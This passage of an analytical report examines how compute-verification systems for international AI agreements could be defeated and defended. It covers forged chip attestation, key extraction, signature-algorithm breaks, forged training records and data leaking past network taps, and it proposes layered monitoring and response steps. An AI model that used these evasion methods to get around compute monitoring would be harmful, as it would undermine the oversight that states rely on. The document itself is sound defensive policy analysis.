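The attack on Nvidia's attestation is the most relevant to AI agreements. Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Every signature was valid, but the report came from a machine that was not doing the work. The attack succeeded because the verifier also relied on the Intel processor's reports, which the team could forge.

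Earlier research had put the price of equipment for such a physical attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do it. The Los Alamos team similarly found that cheap tools defeated seals whose designers had expected expensive attacks. Even $170,000 is trivial to a state, but the lower price means that a host would not need scarce equipment or a specialised laboratory, which an intelligence agency might notice.

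Intel and AMD's position and Nvidia's similar exclusion suit cloud customers better than treaty inspectors. After the attacks became public, some users began checking that a machine was inside a secure cloud facility, or accepting only processors from a list of known machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine should endorse the machine's reports, so that an outsider with a stolen key could not pass off its own machine as one of the organisation's. This helps only if the organisation is trustworthy and keeps attackers away from its hardware. If the organisation is the host, its endorsement adds nothing to the declaration that inspectors are trying to check.

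The researchers attacked machines in their possession and did not show whether they could have done so unnoticed in a data centre with inspectors' cameras and seals. They also attacked commercial products, so their work shows little about how well a guarantee processor in its own enclosure would resist attack. There is no public evidence that a state has used such an attack to deceive a verifier.

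### How far one break spreads

An attack can expose one device's key, affect a whole line of processors, or break a signature algorithm that many manufacturers share. These outcomes have very different consequences for an agreement.

A host that extracts one device's key can sign false reports in that device's name. If the verifier checks only that each report comes from a genuine device, the host could use that one key to sign reports for a whole hall of machines. The host needs many more keys if the verifier keeps a register of devices and notices when one of them reports more work than it could have done.

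Ansari's argument that physical attacks don't scale is much stronger in the case with a register. Even there, it may underestimate a state. Servers for AI training often hold eight AI chips each, so a host with 10,000 AI chips would have about 1,250 servers. If a technician could extract one server's key per day, a team of 50 would finish in 25 working days. (The daily rate is a guess, since Chuang and colleagues give no figure for practised attackers.)

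If a whole line of processors shares a flaw, as in the Milan attack, the host can use the same method on every machine of that type. Each processor has its own root secret, so the host would still have to extract them one at a time, but it could do so by running software, without opening the servers. Someone who holds the root secret can also produce the keys for newer firmware versions. A Milan processor could therefore send a valid report of up-to-date firmware while running an old, vulnerable version, and the verifier could no longer rely on that processor's reports to confirm a repair.

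The attack on Intel servers by Chuang and colleagues extracts one device's key at a time, but it exploits a weakness common to several generations of processors. They report that Intel cannot fix this weakness in existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A verifier could stop trusting a key once it learned the key was stolen, but the host could extract another from a different server.

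A failure of the signature algorithm would be far worse. AMD's reports, for example, use a standard method called ECDSA P-384. Anyone who found a practical way to forge its signatures could sign a false report for any AMD processor without touching a chip. They might also be able to forge the manufacturer's certificates for processors that never existed. A register of real devices would expose the invented processors, but not a false report in the name of a real one. This would be a common-mode failure across brands, because it would affect every manufacturer that relied on the same method. Repair could also be slow, because some cryptography is built into the hardware. Ansari notes that replacing an outdated method may then mean replacing the chip.

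### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Until recently, the sudden failure of a standard cryptographic algorithm seemed fairly unlikely, and people mostly associated it with future quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed since the methods were invented.

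The two companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this wording as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. The weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

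The statement does not show that chip attestation is affected, but it is too early to call attestation safe, because outsiders do not know which methods have the weaknesses or how much work an attack would take. A verifier that relied on signed reports from chips could not tell from the statement whether to doubt any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A host that made the same discovery would have good reason to keep it secret, and its forged signatures would look exactly like real ones.

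## Which safeguards responses carry over to breakable AI chips

A verifier that can no longer trust signed reports from chips has the same options as the IAEA when it doubts a seal. It can replace the device, add measures that do not depend on it, or accept some residual risk. No AI agreement has used any of these options, so judgments about how well they would work rest partly on inference.

### Replacing a chip or its monitor

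The material in a metal cap seal costs about a dollar, and each inspection uses one up. The IAEA needs years to retire a seal design, but an inspector can put a new seal on a suspect container the same day. A chip's identity key is part of the silicon, so it cannot be replaced without replacing the processor, which may cost $30,000.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that engineers can fix some firmware flaws after a chip is made but usually cannot fix hardware flaws. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By one estimate they cite, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023 alone.

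The true extra cost could be lower, because AI companies buy new chips every few years anyway. But waiting for normal turnover would leave the flawed chips in use for a long time, and a host exploiting the flaw would have an incentive to upgrade last.

| | Seal | Chip with a built-in key |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Leaving evidence of opening | Fast computation |
| Cost of one | About $1 to a few thousand dollars | About $30,000 for an H100 |
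| If one device fails | Fit a new seal and measure the contents | Reject its key, though the chip still works |
| If the design fails | Put a new design on the same containers | Buy new chips, unless firmware can fix the flaw |
| What an examiner looks for | Cuts, repairs and differences from a photograph | Unsettled, and some attacks may leave no mark |

Rejecting a stolen key is easy, but it leaves the host with a working chip whose reports nobody accepts. An agreement would therefore need a rule for such chips, such as requiring the host to switch them off or move them to a hall that inspectors watch more closely.

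A separate monitoring device would be easier to replace. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. A network tap reads data passing between chips or servers, and an analog sensor records a signal such as power use or temperature. Hosts could add both to chips they already own. Their designers could also put security ahead of speed, which is hard for a company selling fast processors.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects governments and companies to accept added monitoring only if it costs less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. If designers met these targets, replacing every monitor on $120 billion worth of chips after a break would cost less than $12 billion, and ideally less than $1.2 billion, compared with $120 billion to replace the chips. These figures are targets for equipment that nobody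 has yet manufactured in quantity.

A monitor outside the chip also learns less. Baker and colleagues note that network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key. This requirement conflicts with proposals to encrypt the links between chips. The most thorough taps would require companies to redesign the hardware next to the chip. Simpler arrangements, such as one sensor per server rack, would need fewer devices but leave more room for undeclared work.

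A separate device could also be broken. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had obtained a hardware security module, a component devoted to protecting keys, they had broken its guarantees. That is one person's summary, but it closely resembles the Los Alamos team's experience with seals. The main advantage of a separate monitor is therefore that a verifier could afford to replace it. A sensible verifier would have a second design ready, from another supplier and with a different signature method, and would retire the first on a schedule instead of waiting for someone to defeat it.

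### A design without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a system for rival states that do not trust each other's electronics at all. Each side would distrust a processor made by the other even after inspecting it. Inspection can miss sabotage, as researchers showed by hiding a malicious change in a chip's chemical doping. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, but failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

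The design may include seals and signing keys, but never as the only defence. It works roughly like this:

1. A network tap sits on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside. It computes hashes of the passing traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. Its logic is fixed, so it has no software for an attacker to alter.
2. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier, while the full data stays with the host. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends. The host recomputes the hashes to confirm that none of its secrets are leaving.
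3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. At least three computers from different suppliers check the data. The host trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each repeats the recorded computation and looks for violations.
5. The computers compare their results, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. It may say no more than whether the sample passed.

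A host could not hide a prohibited run by writing an innocent record afterwards, because the record would have to match hashes the verifier already held. A host that cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the cause may be a lie or a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate.

Repeating AI work quickly requires powerful processors, which are hard to secure. Cankaya proposes having a small, trusted computer supervise a fast, untrusted one. The trusted computer passes on the inputs but withholds the host's claimed output, so a compromised processor cannot simply return the expected answer.

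The only parts that both sides must trust are simple ones without digital logic, such as fused-glass optical splitters. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope or take them to a laboratory. Guards, cameras or sensors monitor who enters, which devices they touch and whether anyone has moved a cable. Much of the security therefore depends on measures like those safeguards inspectors already use.

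The table compares what would survive two kinds of failure. It is inferred from Cankaya's design, and its last row covers the personnel measures that Baker and colleagues recommend.

| Layer | Host steals AI chips' keys | Host can forge a widely used signature method |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports from AI chips | Fails | Fails |
| Hashes the verifier already holds | Survives | Survives if the hash function is sound |
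| New hashes from the taps | Survives | Depends on guarding the cable or changing the method |
| Repeating sampled computations | Survives | Survives, but forged approvals might let in false checking software |
| Guards and cable inspections | Survives | Survives |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Survives | Survives |

The system thus copes well with stolen chip keys, because it never relies on the AI chips to report accurately on themselves. It is more vulnerable to a flaw in cryptography that both the taps and the chips use. A broken hash function would be especially harmful, since a host might prepare an innocent record and a prohibited one with the same hash. Using different cryptographic methods in different layers would reduce the risk of this common-mode failure. The IAEA's rule for dual systems similarly requires two devices that one attack cannot disable together.

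The design also depends on access. A host that expelled the inspectors and cut the cables would disable most of the layers at once, as happened in Iran, though the verifier would know. Taps in declared data centres would reveal nothing about a secret one.

Nobody has built or attacked the complete system. Monitoring a large training run would require either a guarded boundary around the whole cluster or taps on extremely fast internal links. A host might also send data past the taps by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second but not eliminate them. The working draft calls for deployment within weeks or months, which seems optimistic given that new seals have taken years to reach routine use.

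### The case for tamper-evident chips

Ansari's case for tolerating breakable chips depends on the attacker's resources. Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules would mostly attack software, while well-funded private groups could also attack selected chips physically. Protection is good enough against both if cheating costs more than compliance. He relies on an attack leaving evidence only when the attacker is a state. A verifier might find that evidence by inspecting chips, cutting some open or noticing inconsistencies in a chip register.

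Demanding tamper-proof chips would probably rule out any agreement, just as demanding undefeatable seals would have ruled out nuclear safeguards. Tamper evidence may be enough to deter a host that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, such a host has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The host must also avoid detection every time it cheats, because the verifier needs to catch it only once.

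But the argument fails if the attack leaves no evidence. Seal designers make sure that opening a seal leaves a mark, whereas designers of commercial AI chips mainly try to protect customers' data from other users and cloud staff. A host that extracted a key with software might leave the chip's package untouched. Ansari himself considers a weakness planted during manufacture the more serious threat from states, and the doping experiment suggests that cutting a chip open might not reveal one. A register would expose a copied key only if the host used the key carelessly, for example in two places at once. Cankaya also points out that hosts can secretly rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment.

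Tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard for AI chips, but there is little reason to think today's chips meet it. An enclosure that inspectors could compare with earlier photographs would come closer to meeting it.

Late detection is another problem. A host that steals plutonium must still make a weapon from it, but one that finishes training a model can copy it immediately. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a prohibited run only once the model can be copied provides information instead of a warning. A verifier that checked every three months might discover a run of about 29 days, as in the earlier example, two months after it ended.

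How much risk to accept is also a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, and seismographs could not have settled the difference. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, made worse because access that reassures one side also helps it spy on the other.

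### Finding altered chips by random examination

Suppose that a host has altered 1 percent of its chips, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If each examination of an altered chip has a 50 percent chance of spotting the alteration, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Cankaya gives a simpler version of this formula, which assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one. That would raise the figure to 95 percent. The result depends heavily on how good the examination is and how many chips the host needs to alter:

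| Share of chips altered | Chance of spotting an alteration in one chip | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 14% |
| None, because the host forges signatures | Not applicable | 0% |

The last row describes a host that can forge signatures without touching a chip. Inspectors cannot detect this by physically examining chips, no matter how many they choose or how skilled they are. They would have to look for the false reports instead, perhaps by comparing reports with power use or network traffic.

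A host that steals keys might also need to alter very few chips, perhaps only one if the verifier kept no register. In a hall of 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include the altered chip 0.3 percent of the time, and the inspectors would recognise it in half of those cases.

The 78 percent figure also depends on the examinations being independent. If the 50 percent instead means that only half of the possible attacks leave a recognisable mark, the chance of detection falls to about 48 percent, and examining more chips cannot raise it above 50 percent.

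If examiners wrongly suspected 1 percent of sound chips, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms, more than the one or two genuine discoveries. Nobody has published a measured rate for either kind of error in examining AI chips, so the probabilities in the table are only illustrations.

### Measuring past computation again

When a seal is inconclusive, inspectors can usually measure the nuclear material. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. If the verifier had relied only on signed reports and then learned that the host could forge them, it could not use the chips to check whether the host had complied.

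A verifier can, however, repeat parts of a past computation if the host has kept good records. For a training run, these would include the code, the data in the order the model received it, and snapshots of the model at regular intervals. The verifier starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with that next snapshot. It needs to check only a few randomly chosen stretches.

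Small differences in how computers round numbers can make an honest run look wrong. To repeat a computation exactly, Cankaya would also record the type of hardware, the software versions, how the host divided the work among chips, and how many inputs the chips processed together. Cankaya has shown that a computation can be repeated exactly for one small language model producing answers. Repeating large training runs is harder, and a verifier might have to allow for small differences.

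A host could also design false records to pass the check. Baker and colleagues give the example of training code that copies in finished values instead of calculating them. A host could also join pieces of different runs into one. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the run to start from random values and use the data in a random order, neither of which the host can choose. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

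Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place. The verifier must also account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, and verified records cover 240,000 of the 300,000 chip-days. At the rate used earlier, the other 60,000 could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁵ threshold. Logs of when each chip was running would help, but power readings show only roughly how much it calculated. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may use from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its capacity, depending on the task.

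Storing the records should be cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data users send to a model would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing that data. Snapshots take more space. A thousand snapshots of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill 140 terabytes, or 70 of the $90 drives in their calculation. Those drives would cost only $6,300, though saving the training program's other working data could multiply that cost several times.

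Confidentiality is a greater obstacle than cost. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping users' data for a short time, perhaps days, especially if checks find no discrepancy. But a weakness in a signature method may become known years after the host first exploited it. As a reasonable compromise, the host could keep encrypted records in its own country for much longer, while the verifier kept only their hashes. The verifier would have to receive the hashes at the time of the work, because the host could compute hashes supplied after the signature method was broken from invented records.

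If the records are missing, the verifier can still return the machines to a known state. Cankaya describes filling a computer's entire memory with random data and then asking for samples of it, so that no room remains for a hidden model. This might take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives. It is like measuring a container and fitting a new seal, except that the host may already have copied the model to a machine elsewhere.

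### Chips that erase their keys

The enclosure proposed for the guarantee processor would resemble an anti-evidence seal, since it would erase its secrets when it sensed an intrusion. Ansari says it could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this kind of protection as tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in.

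Disabling the chip as well as erasing its key prevents the host from using it for a prohibited run. If only the key were erased, the host would still have a working processor that sends no reports, and might trigger the erasure on purpose and blame an accident.

A Time Trap's secret matters only until the next inspection, while a chip's identity key may last as long as the chip. The chip also uses its keys to sign reports, and each signing gives an attacker another chance to measure its power use or disturb its operation.

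The Los Alamos designs suggest that the enclosure could also send an all-clear signal from a secret list of random values, as in Town Crier monitoring. Checking the values would not require a signature, so the host could not fake the all-clear by forging signatures. The signal could confirm only that the enclosure had detected no intrusion, not what the chip had computed. It would be worthless if the host could read the list without setting off the sensors.

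Both approaches therefore need the same test, in which skilled attackers try to reach the secret before the device erases it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes such an enclosure, says that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Testing devices before states rely on them

Early adversarial testing matters even more for chips than for seals, because a flaw found after manufacture may be permanent. But hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.

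An agreement could require outsiders to attack the first designs, working prototypes and finished devices taken from the production line. It should also include the blind trials that the seal studies mostly lacked. The trials would replace the assumed 50 percent in the sampling example with a measured rate, and would show how often examiners accuse an honest host.

The testing would have to continue after deployment. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, expect that AI capabilities will change in cycles of 6 to 24 months and that inspection procedures will therefore need continual revision. An assessment of an AI chip could become outdated much sooner than one of a seal.

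Daley recommends that states begin joint tests before they commit to negotiating positions. He cites a group of scientific experts who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

### Who should learn of a break

Publishing an attack on a device warns everyone who relies on it but also shows hosts how to cheat. The Los Alamos team mostly withheld its methods, which protected the seals but left outsiders unable to check its results. For sensitive tests, Daley proposes that a panel trusted by both sides keep the methods secret and release the conclusions, along with how uncertain they are.

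The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show why a treaty needs its own disclosure rule. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, which was a reasonable way to give defenders time. But if the United States and another country had been relying on signatures with the same weakness, the United States would have known about it first. Nothing indicates that the US government misused the information.

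An agreement could require each state to report such a break to a joint technical body within a fixed number of days. No one could fully enforce this duty, because a state could keep a discovery secret. But a state would still have some reason to comply under a bilateral agreement, because each state is both inspector and host. If one state hides a weakness and the other finds it too, the other could use it against the first state's inspectors.

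### What to do on the day of a break

The parties also need to agree beforehand on how to respond to a break, because once someone has announced one, each government will know which response would help it and which would hurt it. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of some or all of the host's AI clusters. They compare the focused investigation to the IAEA's practice of re-establishing the inventory at a nuclear facility after an ambiguous result.

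A procedure based on these proposals and on safeguards practice might have five steps:

1. The joint technical body decides whether the break affects one device, a whole product line or a shared cryptographic method.
2. The verifier stops accepting the affected reports. It treats earlier ones as doubtful, going back to the earliest date when a host could plausibly have used the attack.
3. Inspectors rely more on layers that the break does not affect, such as network taps, guards and interviews, and increase their random checks.
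4. The host supplies stored records from the doubtful period, and the verifier repeats samples of the work.
5. If a serious gap remains, the host pauses the affected machines or accepts closer supervision until it has installed a new monitor.

The first two steps should apply to every party automatically, so that rejecting a report does not amount to an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give another reason for automatic triggers. States have historically been reluctant to demand a special inspection of a suspected violator with a powerful patron.

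Pausing 4 million H100s would cost about $192 million a day at the rental price Baker and colleagues use, $2 an hour each. Hosts would resist a pause, and a rival might welcome an excuse to impose one. The agreement should therefore limit a pause to the machines in doubt and specify what evidence would end it.

Cankaya warns against treating every technical mismatch as cheating, because false accusations could quickly destroy an agreement. But if hosts can always blame a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating. The draft calls for trials to find out which faults are common, and for a procedure that gradually discloses more information until the parties can attribute the problem to error or malice. It leaves the details of the procedure open. The IAEA often avoids having to decide between error and malice by measuring the material again, whatever happened to the seal.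 An AI verifier could recheck computation this way only if the host had kept the records and the verifier had received their hashes before the break.
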